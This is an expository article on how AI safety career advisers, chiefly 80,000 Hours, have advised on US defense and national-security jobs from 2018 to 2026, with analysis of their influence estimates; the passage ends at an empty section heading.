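# Career advice from the AI safety community on defense and national-security jobs

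## Who gives this advice and which jobs it covers

Since about 2018, a few organisations in the AI safety community have published advice on whether taking a defense or national-security job, such as one at the Pentagon, would make an AI catastrophe less likely. The community is a loose network of researchers, funders and campaigners who want to prevent such catastrophes. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Someone who takes one of these jobs might influence how the United States, which has the world's largest military budget, builds, buys and uses AI. They might also speed up an arms race or lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it. The advice mostly addresses Americans, because most of the government posts require US citizenship.

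### The advisers and their money

80,000 Hours, a British charity, probably has the widest reach. It publishes free research on careers, advises people one to one and runs a job board. It says that over a million people visit its site each year and that thousands have changed careers because of its work. The newsletter that carried its *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) had more than 500,000 subscribers.

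According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the charity had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, including over £20 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving began as a project within GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who have a foundation called Good Ventures.

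The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a younger American nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find temporary placements in government and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) carries Horizon's recruiting text, which appeals to the government's need for people who understand AI and biotechnology. Horizon also runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website with more than 100 guides to working in US technology policy. The site's agency profiles explain what an agency does, which of its offices deal with AI and how to get a job there. Horizon also releases these profiles as a podcast, *US Federal Agency Profiles*. Such guides go out of date quickly, and the podcast version of the Defense Department profile dates from August 2024, before the president and the department's name changed.

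The third source of advice, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, is mainly a noticeboard. It lists jobs, fellowships and courses, and tags each by its "route to impact", such as direct impact or skill-building. Most of its listings come from 80,000 Hours and from Probably Good, another career-advice organisation.

These three are less independent of one another than they look. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also Horizon's initial funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles Horizon's donors from tax filings, lists Good Ventures first. Shared funding does not make the advice wrong, but when the board lists a job that 80,000 Hours recommends, the listing is not an independent second opinion.

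### The risks, and why a defense ministry bears on them

80,000 Hours includes loss of control, great-power conflict and catastrophic misuse of AI in its list of world problems. A fourth worry, the race to the bottom, recurs throughout its guide *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023).

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues ends nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. Defense ministries matter here partly because they use AI where mistakes can kill people. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, years before the career advice began, and has since updated it. The Federation of American Scientists wrote at the time that the directive covered weapons that can pick and attack targets without further human action, and that it aimed to reduce failures, including those caused by coding errors and enemy hacking.

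The advisers worry most about a very capable general system escaping human control, which is still some way from a malfunctioning drone. 80,000 Hours links defense jobs to that risk through purchasing. It argues that government spending shapes what AI companies build, so an official who helps to spend the money can push for particular safety features. *The US AI policy landscape*, its November 2025 guide, gives a figure of about $11 billion for autonomous military applications in 2024, taken from a Pentagon budget request.

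Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using AI to cause severe harm, for example to attack a country's power grid. Few organizations other than the US government have the resources to defend against such attacks, which is one of the main reasons 80,000 Hours gives for working there. Governments can also misuse AI, and the charity lists extreme concentration of power as a separate problem.

Defense jobs are linked to great-power war because defense ministries plan and fight wars. Their link to the race to the bottom, in which each developer or state cuts safety work for fear of falling behind, is less obvious. One side expects a large reward for getting advanced AI first, so it moves effort from safety research to making systems more powerful. A rival that sees or suspects this does the same. Suspicion alone can keep the race going, as it did in the nuclear arms race. In a note to the 2019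 guide, 80,000 Hours credits the scholar Ben Buchanan with the point that a promise not to race achieves little unless the other side believes it. A rival would look at a defense ministry's budgets and public statements, among other things. The same guide warns that some kinds of government involvement could make the race worse, which is a problem for anyone who joins the government to slow it.

### Eight kinds of job

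The advice covers national-security jobs, meaning jobs in a defense, intelligence or related security body and jobs whose main work is to advise, oversee or supply one. The biggest employer is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. It has almost 3 million people and a yearly budget of over $800 billion, according to the revised 2019 guide. Many of these jobs require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The government grants it after a background investigation. Some employers are borderline cases. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of AI chips on national-security grounds but is part of the Department of Commerce, so one could argue either way about including it.

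Policy offices write rules and strategy. At the Pentagon, the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office handles policy for some of the extra reviews that certain weapons must pass, and it advises the under secretary of defense for policy on new technology. An official there may never work with an AI system but can affect the conditions under which the military uses one.

Research-funding agencies, such as DARPA for the military and IARPA for the intelligence agencies, decide which technologies get early funding. DARPA spends about $4 billion a year, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The US AI policy landscape*. A programme manager at either agency is often responsible for research projects worth more than $10 million a year.

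Test and evaluation means checking whether a system is reliable and safe enough, both before and after the military fields it. One listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, with a deadline of August 17, 2026, sought a computer scientist at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, to assess the robustness, bias and security of AI systems for national-security uses. The salary was $121,785 to $158,322 a year. The board tagged the job as "direct high impact on an important cause". Of all the job types, this looks closest to what the AI safety community already does, which may explain the tag. But a good test result also clears a system for use, which a tag like this can't convey.

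Intelligence analysts tell decision-makers what other states and groups are doing. They might assess how advanced a rival's AI industry is or watch for dangerous uses of technology, both of which 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* mentions. Other intelligence jobs involve building things. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has advertised for people to work on campaigns of 18 to 36 months in AI, advanced computing and space. The directorate behind the campaigns describes itself as "squarely focused on winning the geostrategic competition", which might concern someone whose main fear is a race between great powers.

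Uniformed service means joining the armed forces, for example as an Army officer. 80,000 Hours has advised against joining as a way into AI policy, because recruits start on work unrelated to AI and have many ranks to climb. It does value military experience that people already have.

Contractors do much of the government's research and analysis. Some work for private firms, and others for federally funded research and development centres, which are outside organisations that the government pays to do technical and policy work. In a typical post, a systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA) contractor supports a research-funding agency and may later become a programme manager there. This group also includes other kinds of suppliers, such as Security Level 5, a San Francisco organisation that works on protecting advanced AI infrastructure from hostile states. It has advertised for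 a senior director to build relationships with national-security institutions, at a salary of up to $280,000.

In Congress, the House and Senate armed services committees oversee the military, and their work covers autonomous weapons and defense purchasing. The intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies and deal with cyber intelligence and AI competition with China. If a staff member on the Senate Armed Services Committee drafts a clause on testing AI weapons, her best chance of getting it passed is to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, because stand-alone bills rarely pass and Congress treats this annual defense bill as one it must pass.

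Think tanks have no formal power. Their staff write studies, brief officials and wait until somebody wants their ideas. One example is a researcher at the Center for a New American Security who publishes on military AI. Many people move between these kinds of job over a career, and some employers fit more than one category. The 2019 guide lists RAND as a think tank, while the later guide gives it as the best-known example of a government contractor.

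### Terms for weighing an offer

In this debate, influence means the difference one person makes to an institution's decisions about AI, compared with whoever would otherwise hold the job. That difference matters more than the prestige of the post. Suppose an office has a 30% chance of adopting a good testing rule with the ordinary candidate in the job, and a 35% chance with a particular applicant. The applicant's influence on that decision is five percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such an effect. 80,000 Hours said in its 2019 guide that it did not know how much a concern for the long-term effects of AI would improve on the decisions a talented official would make anyway.

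Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a candidate declined the job, is probably lower in the Pentagon's AI jobs than in most. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a department that created over 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of 2026 while neglecting how it hires. But even if the department could easily find another engineer with the candidate's skills, it might not find one who would object to a badly tested system.

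Acceleration means making powerful or military AI arrive, or reach the field, sooner than it otherwise would. A person can cause it through their own work or by intensifying competition. The issue is familiar from jobs at AI companies, and 80,000 Hours once published 11 anonymous answers on whether people who want to prevent a catastrophe should take roles that also advance AI capabilities. In some defense jobs, acceleration is the whole purpose. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) exists to spread the use of AI through the department. In *Work with Us*, it tells candidates for chief AI architect: "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability."

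80,000 Hours counts lending legitimacy to dangerous deployments among the ways its readers could do harm in national-security work. People known for caring about safety can make a risky use of AI look acceptable by taking part in it. Critics outside the community go further. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that Cold War analysts of nuclear systems helped settle how much risk society would accept, and that engineers still judge defense systems against those thresholds. Governments have not agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI, and the critics fear that AI technologists will set weaker ones and present them as safety standards.

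Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person have more effect later. It can justify taking a job that does little good in itself. An intern in Congress, for example, mostly answers phones but learns how Congress works. A security clearance is also career capital because it makes the holder more competitive for other jobs that require one.

Influence and acceleration are easy to define separately but hard to separate in a real job. For example, the post in CDAO's *Policy & Strategy Analyst* is in an office whose stated mission is to "accelerate the adoption" of data, analytics and AI. The analyst might write a clear rule that units must test a targeting aid on realistic data before they use it. That is influence, because it makes military AI safer by keeping some untested tools out of the field. But the rule also speeds adoption if some commanders had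 held off buying only because nobody could tell them what the rules allowed.

Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for emerging capabilities as a deputy assistant secretary of defense, spoke publicly about both adopting military AI and setting norms for its use. Clark's *DOD Increases AI Capacity Through Strategy, Alignment*, published by the department's own news service, reports Horowitz's view that changes to organisation and strategy had made the Pentagon better at fielding new technology, especially AI. In another official account, on the website of the Air Force's Air Education and Training Command, Horowitz described norms for the responsible use of military AI and the department's effort to persuade other countries to endorse them.

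## How the advice changed from 2018 to 2026

80,000 Hours has published advice on AI policy careers throughout this period, so its documents are the best record of how thinking about defense jobs changed. The early documents list the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies among many other possible employers. By November 2026, the charity had published a separate career review of national-security work and was warning readers more directly that they could do harm in those jobs.

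### A few names in a list

The advice available in 2018 was Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which appeared on the charity's site on June 7, 2017. Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it with help from the charity's staff. The site's editors have since added links to later work, including a forum post from 2022, but the core of the text is old and still includes the remark that OpenAI did not exist two years earlier.

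Brundage said he did not know which part of government was the best place to study the long-term effects of AI. His examples were the White House science office and the defense and intelligence communities, including IARPA, DARPA and the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studies long-range military trends. He chose these because they had influence over AI and had already funded or carried out relevant work. He suggested that readers who wanted to affect policy on autonomous weapons consider the National Security Council or the office of the under secretary of defense for policy. The same passage also suggested the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so a reader could have taken it as advice to work at the Pentagon or to campaign against its weapons.

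This was a weak recommendation. Brundage thought research would do more good than advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to promote and he expected it to be years before implementing long-term AI policy became critical. The field was also tiny. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, another early career review, estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research, and described policy work as equally important but more neglected. Brundage did call the security implications of AI a "particularly critical area of research", and he noted that AI policy had too few experts in security and intelligence. But he seems to have been encouraging security scholars to take up AI more than urging AI safety people to join the Pentagon.

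His warnings were about what people say and publish. Someone could make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence brings a strategic advantage over rivals without saying enough about cooperation, or could discredit the field with poor or sensational analysis. Neither warning covers the risk that an employer will misuse good work.

In January 2019, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus from AI policy in general to the US government. Niel Bowerman, its specialist on AI policy careers, wrote a long article arguing for this focus. An archive page, *Long-term AI policy*, lists the article as last updated in July 2023, and the article's address now leads to the revised text. The most reliable evidence for the original wording is 80,000 Hours' post announcing the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, which includes its opening, summary and list of contents.

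The charity had talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and outside advisers and researchers. It recommended working on US AI policy much more firmly than Brundage had recommended any government job. It told thoughtful Americans with the right education that this work "may be one of your highest impact options", and said there was room for hundreds of people. The announcement mentions neither defense nor intelligence. The main risk it describes is a race to the bottom, which governments could contribute to or actively prevent. Its contents list includes a section called "Be careful to avoid doing harm".

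Two other traces of the 2019 article survive. Giving Compass, a site for donors, reprinted a passage in which Bowerman wrote that "we have not seen evidence of much engagement" by governments with speculative, long-term risks. The charity cut that sentence from the 2023 text. According to a footnote in the revision, a federal budget figure of $1.2 trillion comes from the original, so the charity's rough estimate of how much money an official oversees probably dates from 2019 too. Neither trace concerns the Pentagon, so it is safest to date the specific advice about defense offices to the revision.

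### The 2023 revision and the 2024 ranking

80,000 Hours' revised *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* came out about eight months after ChatGPT. The charity said that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had increased interest in regulating AI. It added that catastrophic risks had also become a more prominent topic, which might create opportunities for policies to reduce them.

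The revised 80,000 Hours article named four Pentagon bodies that might have significant influence on AI policy, along with IARPA, the National Security Agency and science advisers across the intelligence agencies. It did not rank them, but it listed the use of AI in critical systems, "particularly in the military and intelligence communities", among the policy areas where work was likely to have the most impact.

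The charity also saw the Department of Defense as a place to gain experience. A reader could take a job there unrelated to AI and use it to get an AI job later, although the charity thought a first job that touched on AI might by then be better, because interest in the subject had grown. The path also offered a fallback if AI policy came to nothing, since someone in the national-security community could still work on preventing biological catastrophes or a war between great powers.

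In the article, the charity was enthusiastic about government work overall, but it expected the typical person in AI policy to have little social impact and based its case on the small chance of a very large impact. As well as advising against joining the military, it advised against most entry-level jobs in the executive branch, because it is hard to rise from the bottom of the bureaucracy.

The charity gave three warnings specific to US AI policy. Someone known as an effective altruist who behaved badly in government could damage the whole community's reputation. A careless one could leak confidential information and lose the trust of officials and AI companies. Some kinds of government involvement might also worsen a race to the bottom, and the charity said that if this were true, readers should take care not to add to the problem by accident.

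In 2024 the charity moved AI governance and policy to the top of its ranking of career paths, from being one of a few top-recommended paths a year earlier. The path includes policy work at companies, think tanks, universities and several governments, so someone could accept the ranking and still think the Pentagon is a poor choice.

80,000 Hours continued to support government work when conditions there got worse. In *Ask a career advisor* (February 2025), an adviser told a frustrated government employee that staying to work on AI policy could make sense for someone willing to bet on having an impact. The adviser, who was discussing government in general, also warned about burnout and job insecurity and suggested nonprofits, think tanks and research institutes as alternatives.

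### Choosing a place to work, 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide to the US policy landscape mostly explains how to choose an employer. It tells readers to build career capital, work backwards from the AI problem that worries them most, look for institutions with real power, prepare for moments when policy can change quickly, and consider their own strengths. The defense department does well on power. The guide uses it as an example of legal authority because it funds and deploys autonomous weapons, and describes the department's tests of AI for planning supply routes, reading satellite images and making battlefield decisions.

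The answer is less obvious when readers work backwards from a problem. For those most worried that competition over AI could lead to conflict, the charity suggested international agreements on safety standards, or rules that tie access to the best chips to safety and security practices. Neither is mainly defense work. For those who feared an AI takeover, it suggested requiring safety evaluations or funding research to make AI systems more secure and easier to audit. A programme manager at DARPA or someone at a civilian agency might do some of that.

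The guide makes four points for people considering a federal agency: the jobs vary enormously, political appointees change with each administration, many posts require a security clearance, and hiring is slow and opaque. All four concern getting and keeping a suitable job rather than the harm a person might do in one.

80,000 Hours had published a review called *AI policy in the US government* by May 2026. It rated the career path "recommended" after what it called a medium-depth investigation. The review listed five parts of the executive branch as especially likely to be relevant to AI policy: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and the intelligence community. It attached a warning only to Defense, which it said had "significant potential for harm", and the charity had not recommended many jobs there.

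That statement describes what the charity had done so far, and it is unclear whether staff had examined many Pentagon jobs and rejected most of them or had looked at only a few. Still, it is the most discouraging thing 80,000 Hours had written about the department. It is also odd that the charity was not similarly discouraging about the intelligence agencies, since their work can influence military decisions too.

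### A review of its own

Later in 2026 the charity published *AI safety in national security* as a separate career review. It was on the blog by November 25, just above a post about the newly elected Congress, so it probably came out that month.

In the blog's summary, 80,000 Hours bases its argument on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. It counts autonomous weapons, cyber capabilities and intelligence analysis that informs decisions about the use of force among the most consequential, and potentially most dangerous, uses of AI. It argues that few people in the field understand the full range of risks from advanced AI, so someone who does could reduce some of the worst ones. The earlier documents mostly argued that government mattered and listed Defense as one employer. The new argument would apply to a defense job even if the rest of government had no interest in AI.

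The drawbacks include slow entry, secrecy in much of the work, and "a serious risk of contributing to harm". Many of the jobs also restrict how people live and express themselves. An employee may have no colleagues whose main motive is AI safety, which could make it hard to notice the job changing their views. The charity also wants applicants to be comfortable working alongside the military and serving US interests specifically. That probably rules out a fair number of effective altruists, many of whom give foreigners' interests the same weight as their compatriots'.

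The texts support the idea that defense went from one option within AI policy to a path with its own review, but they don't show that the charity became keener on it. The government review, with its warning about Defense, had already come out about six months or more before the new review, whose summary lists three advantages and three drawbacks.

The summary includes reasons to care about national security but none for reviewing it separately. One possible reason is that a Senate aide and an intelligence analyst need different advice about secrecy and harm, and a single review can't include much of it for both. By then, the charity also had separate reviews of technical governance and AI security, and it had nearly doubled in size since mid-2025. The new review may be due as much to that expansion as to a new view of the military.

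### AI companies or the government

In 2023, 80,000 Hours preferred AI companies. It generally recommended a policy job at a company such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI over a similarly senior one in Washington. 80,000 Hours gave several reasons:

- The companies were likely to matter more than the government to the development of AI in the near term.
- They had fewer senior people, so each one probably had more effect.
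- A person could move from a company into government fairly easily.
- Company staff would spend less time on unrelated work to get promoted, and they would learn more about AI.

That sentence cannot be the original wording, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not exist under those names in January 2019. The preference may be older. Brundage had already told readers who wanted to put policy into practice that AI companies should be high on their list, though for DeepMind and OpenAI he was confident only about jobs in areas such as safety, policy and security. 80,000 Hours also qualified the later preference, warning in its separate review of work at leading AI labs that some jobs there could do substantial harm and that readers should probably avoid certain roles.

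The 2023 article also gave a reason to favour government jobs, because the charity thought AI policy work was more neglected inside key governments than at the top labs. It still advised people to go to a company first and perhaps move to government later, for example if the US government decided to take a more active role in AI.

Two years later, the advice no longer presented AI companies as the better place to be. The November 2025 guide opens with the claim that the US government "may be the single most important actor for shaping how AI develops". In the 2026 government review, 80,000 Hours mentions jobs at AI companies as a credential for getting into policy, alongside technical degrees, research and fellowships. The 2023 advice already gave this as one of the reasons to join a company.

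80,000 Hours did not explain this reversal in the 2025 guide or the 2026 review. The most likely explanation is that its condition had been met. By November 2025 the charity was describing a government that restricted chip exports, tested advanced models for dangerous capabilities and integrated AI into military work. The 2024 ranking fits this explanation, although it also covered company policy jobs.

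Later in 2026, the charity did give reasons for being less keen on AI companies. In a post on the 80,000 Hours blog, podcast host Rob Wiblin asked everyone who works at one to reconsider whether the job was still their best opportunity. He thought that helping to make models more capable looked worse than before, especially if it led AI systems to start improving themselves sooner, and that there was less and less need to help with purely commercial work. He also saw new opportunities outside the companies. In another post, however, he wanted the companies to have more staff who would object openly to what their employers did. Someone could follow Wiblin's advice by staying at Anthropic and objecting openly or by leaving to work in Congress, but his advice doesn't have much to do with taking a job at the Pentagon.

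### From racing to legitimation

The early documents all warn about races between countries or companies. Brundage feared that careless talk would encourage an arms race, Bowerman's 2019 summary named a race to the bottom as one of the main ways AI could go wrong, and the 2023 revision warned officials not to make a race more likely.

The 2026 government review from 80,000 Hours has a different list, with three ways to cause harm by accident: tying AI safety to one political camp, suggesting that the risks are lower or better managed than they are, and suppressing technology that would have been very useful. Racing is not on the list. The second item comes close to legitimation, since an official known for caring about safety can reassure people just by being present. The national-security summary explicitly warns about lending legitimacy to dangerous AI deployments.

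This reverses an older concern about reputation. In 2017 and 2023, advisers feared that a clumsy or dishonest person would damage the community's reputation and make it harder for others to work with government. The 2026 warning is that somebody else might use the community's good reputation. If the Pentagon fields a badly tested targeting system, a respected safety researcher's involvement could make the system easier to defend. This could happen even if the researcher behaved impeccably, so the earlier advice to be honest and trustworthy does not solve the problem.

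In its 2023 article, the charity told readers that they might have to carry out a senior colleague's plan that they disagreed with. It listed this under personal fit, next to tight deadlines and communication skills, as if the issue were whether a reader could tolerate it and not whether the plan might do harm. In a defense ministry, readers may also have to consider whether anyone should carry out the plan.

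The charity explains that it regards government work as riskier than most other AI governance paths because small policies can have large effects and the government is slow to reverse a mistake. It doesn't say why legitimation in particular now deserves a warning, so the reason must be mostly inferred. One plausible cause is that military AI had become an everyday matter by then, so there were proposed deployments that people could lend credibility to. Another may be the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which made the terms on which safety-minded people help the military a public question.

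80,000 Hours was still worried about AI races. The same blog page has a video challenging the argument for racing China and an interview about how the two countries could verify a pause in AI training. This concern had become part of the charity's general case for slowing down, but the national-security summary doesn't list it among the drawbacks. Applicants would benefit from seeing it alongside those drawbacks, because a defense job can intensify competition even if nobody outside the workplace knows who holds it.

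### Shorter plans

In 2017, Brundage suggested that people without strong credentials spend "the next few years" gaining knowledge and experience, and he thought they might then rise quickly because so few others were qualified. In January 2019, 80,000 Hours took a longer view in its advice on working in the US government. It described roles that "may one day allow" people to work on the most relevant parts of AI policy, and weighed the chance of having little impact over a whole career. The 2023 revision dropped the words "one day".

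Otherwise the revised advice still assumed slow progress in AI. 80,000 Hours recommended law degrees and prestigious master's programmes, and warned that a turning point in AI might not come during a reader's career. A footnote still cited a median expert estimate that full automation of all human jobs was 122 years away. On that timetable, a reader could spend ten years working towards a senior Pentagon job with little downside.

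By November 2025, 80,000 Hours was offering a second timetable for readers who expected the most important decisions within three to five years. It said they should probably work on AI sooner, while still building career capital. It suggested shorter or part-time master's degrees instead of long law degrees or doctorates, fellowships that place people in government quickly, and jobs in Congress, which often require only a bachelor's degree. Its reason was that AI was developing fast, and many people thought the best time to act was before the systems became very powerful, which might be quite soon. But the same guide also warned newcomers against concentrating on AI too early.

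A year later, expected timelines had shortened again. 80,000 Hours wrote on its blog that the new Congress's term might be the two most important years in AI's development. Wiblin reported that many technical staff, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, thought companies might be able to hand AI research over to AI systems as early as the following year, or if not, in 2028 or 2029.

Defense jobs are hard to fit into plans this short. Suppose a student begins a two-year master's degree in September 2026 and then waits a year for a clearance, which is within the range the 2025 guide gives for White House jobs. She would start work at the most junior level in the middle of 2029, when some of the decisions she hoped to influence may already have been made. An engineer who already has a clearance, or a civil servant who is already fairly senior, would lose much less time. In its 2026 government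 review, 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, but thinks the civil service could suit people who are already senior or have built up career capital elsewhere.

### The documents compared

| Year | Document | Recommendation | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, in force in 2018 | Brundage, guide to AI policy and strategy | Defense and intelligence bodies are possible places for long-term research | Encouraging an arms race or discrediting the field |
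| January 2019 | 80,000 Hours, announcement of Bowerman's article | US AI policy for well-qualified Americans, with no mention of defense | A race to the bottom |
| July 2023 | 80,000 Hours, revised article | Defense and intelligence are among many relevant employers, but an AI company is usually a better start | Worsening a race, damaging the community's reputation or leaking information |
| 2024 | Ranking of career paths | AI governance and policy comes first | The ranking covers the whole field, not defense in particular |
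| November 2025 | 80,000 Hours, US policy landscape | Choose by problem, power, timing and fit; Defense has power over military AI | Specialising too early or arriving too late |
| By May 2026 | 80,000 Hours, US government review | Government work is recommended, but few Defense Department jobs are | Significant potential for harm at Defense |
| By November 2026 | 80,000 Hours, summary of the national-security review | National-security work could reduce some of the most serious risks | Lending legitimacy to dangerous deployments |

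## Estimating how much influence one job gives

The case for taking a defense job to reduce AI risk has five premises:

1. The state will matter to how advanced AI turns out.
2. Individuals inside the state can change what it does.
3. Few people there understand the risks.
4. Someone who enters has a fair chance of reaching a post that counts.
5. That person would make better decisions than whoever would otherwise hold the post.

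80,000 Hours argues for most of these in its 2023 article on US AI policy, though not as a list. All five have to hold, so good evidence for four doesn't make up for a weak fifth. The invented applicant would, if hired, raise an office's chance of adopting a good testing rule from 30% to 35%. If she has a 10% chance of ever getting the job, her expected influence at the start of her career is half a percentage point. If the decision also has only a 25% chance of coming up while she is there, her expected influence falls to an eighth of a point, or 1 in 800. That could justify a career if the rule would help prevent a catastrophe, but not if it would mostly add paperwork.

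### The state, its staff and what they know

The US government's power is a reason to work in government, but not specifically in defense. Its yearly budget of about $6.4 trillion roughly equals the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies, according to 80,000 Hours, and it can tax AI companies, regulate them or make them put government contracts first.

Leicht's *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on how states take control of powerful technologies, gives a reason to look at national security in particular. He describes US officials moving towards limiting who can use the most capable models and giving intelligence agencies control over AI policy that technology entrepreneurs had held. He says officials often partly reverse such moves, but he expects the trend to continue. If he is right, an intelligence job could matter more than it seemed to in 2023. Leicht also fears that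 the trend will concentrate power dangerously.

Most of the evidence that individuals can change what the state does is testimony. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours could describe a time they had a large positive effect, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a potentially better use. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and concluded only that such officials feel they sometimes have a large influence. The interviews can support little more than that, since people tend to remember their successes.

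A better argument is that elected officials are generalists who rely on specialists to help set priorities as well as carry them out. In its 2026 review of government work, 80,000 Hours went further, saying even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to agency experts and congressional staff. It did not estimate how often this happens.

The career that the advisers have in mind has at least one public example, Teddy Collins. He spent five years at the AI company DeepMind, then joined the Biden White House and helped write the 2024 national security memorandum on AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. His career shows that someone with a background in AI can reach a position where he could affect policy, but not how much influence he had, which depends on what the memorandum would have said without him.

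Few people inside government understand the risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes small, overextended teams at DARPA, the national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing advanced models. Most American experts in AI security work elsewhere. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alone employ hundreds of researchers on safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

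But officials who complain about a shortage of AI expertise are often worried about something other than loss of control. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told ChinaTalk in July 2025 that the Defense Department didn't need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed". He was concerned about speed because AI can find flaws in software, and he thought whoever first used it to repair their own systems and get into an opponent's would gain a large but temporary advantage. An engineer who shared that concern could supply the expertise these officials want without ever thinking about loss of control.

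Officials' gap in knowledge about alignment may also be closing. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is about alignment problems in national security. If officials can learn about the subject from a Washington think tank, one more person who already knows about it adds a little less.

### How much money an official oversees

To roughly estimate how much influence officials have, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each of four levels of seniority. The article's text gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, and a footnote gives the higher 2022 figure of $1.7 trillion. The published results match the footnote, so the charity probably updated the table but not the text.

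| Group | People | Published by 80,000 Hours | With $1.2 trillion | With $1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 | $740,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million | $142 million |
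| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million | $425 million |

The Senior Executive Service is the layer of officials just below the political appointees. Judging by the text, the published figures seem about 40% too high, but the choice of budget is a small problem compared with double counting.

Every row divides the same budget, so the table counts the same dollars for political appointees, for the senior executives who work under them, and for the analysts who work under those executives. Congress and the president also have a say over all of it. A group's true average is the budget multiplied by the group's share of the control over it, divided by the number of people in the group. The table's figures use a share of 100%, so they are the most that each average could be. If political appointees had 30% of the control, for instance, their average would be about $128 million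 each instead of $425 million.

80,000 Hours acknowledges the double counting and calls the results more of an upper bound. It also guesses that they greatly overstate junior people's influence and understate senior people's. The results can be an upper bound and still understate senior people's influence only if "senior people" means particular individuals. The average for all political appointees can't be higher than $425 million, but a deputy secretary of defense may well oversee far more than the average.

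The table is even less useful to someone considering the Pentagon. The Defense Department accounts for about half of the $1.7 trillion, but its workforce of almost 3 million is larger than the 2.3 million in the top row, so the table must leave out most of the uniformed military. Dividing the department's $800 billion by its workforce gives about $270,000 per person, and most of that money has nothing to do with AI. The size of a DARPA programme manager's portfolio, often more than $10 million a year, is more useful because the manager has a direct say in which projects the money supports.

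Budgets also don't reflect the value of some of the most important things a government can do. As 80,000 Hours points out, negotiating an agreement that prevents a race to the bottom might cost very little.

### The odds of reaching a senior post

80,000 Hours says a federal employee in Washington can expect to spend 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service. This is an average, and most people never reach that level while a few spend much of their career in it. The charity calls its model very simplistic and doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

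The article's own counts give a figure lower than 6%. In a stable workforce where people have careers of similar length, the average share of a career spent in the service equals the service's share of all jobs. The article gives about 7,000 such posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington, which comes to 1.9%. Adding the political appointees raises it to only 3.2%. To get 6% from 7,000 posts, Washington would need about 117,000 federal employees.

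The charity then guesses that its average reader would have more than a 6% chance of promotion into the service, which may be right even if the first figure is wrong. The chance of promotion is the average share of a career spent in the service divided by the share that promoted people spend there. If the average share is 1.9% and promoted people spend a quarter of their careers in the service, the chance is 7.6%. The chance drops below 6% only if promoted people spend more than about 12 or 13 years of a 40-year career there.

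The charity thinks its readers would do better than average, especially those with degrees from top law or policy schools. It says it has no data on this and is relying on conventional wisdom in Washington. It cites its own earlier estimate that graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools who ran for Congress had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of winning a seat. That suggests elite credentials help in politics, but it is little evidence that they would help a machine-learning engineer get promoted at the Pentagon.

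The article also calculates how many people should try. The charity wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, because it expected at least that many senior offices to be involved. If each entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, filling 20 posts takes about 200 entrants. It would take 400 if the chance were 5%, or if it were 10% but only half of those who reached senior roles worked in an office that dealt with AI. According to the article, very few political appointments have anything to do with AI.

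The figure of 200 estimates how many people the field could use, but it doesn't show that government is the best option for any one of them. 80,000 Hours makes the same point, noting that the calculation ignores what those people could have done elsewhere and that each extra person adds less as the posts fill up.

All these odds apply to a whole career. In *It’s still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours' audience in November 2026 that a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months if AI soon matched the best human researchers, though she accepted there might be more time. On that timetable, a new graduate has almost no chance of reaching the Senior Executive Service soon enough. The case for joining would then depend on junior staff having real influence, which has not been quantified.

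### Stopping bad policies

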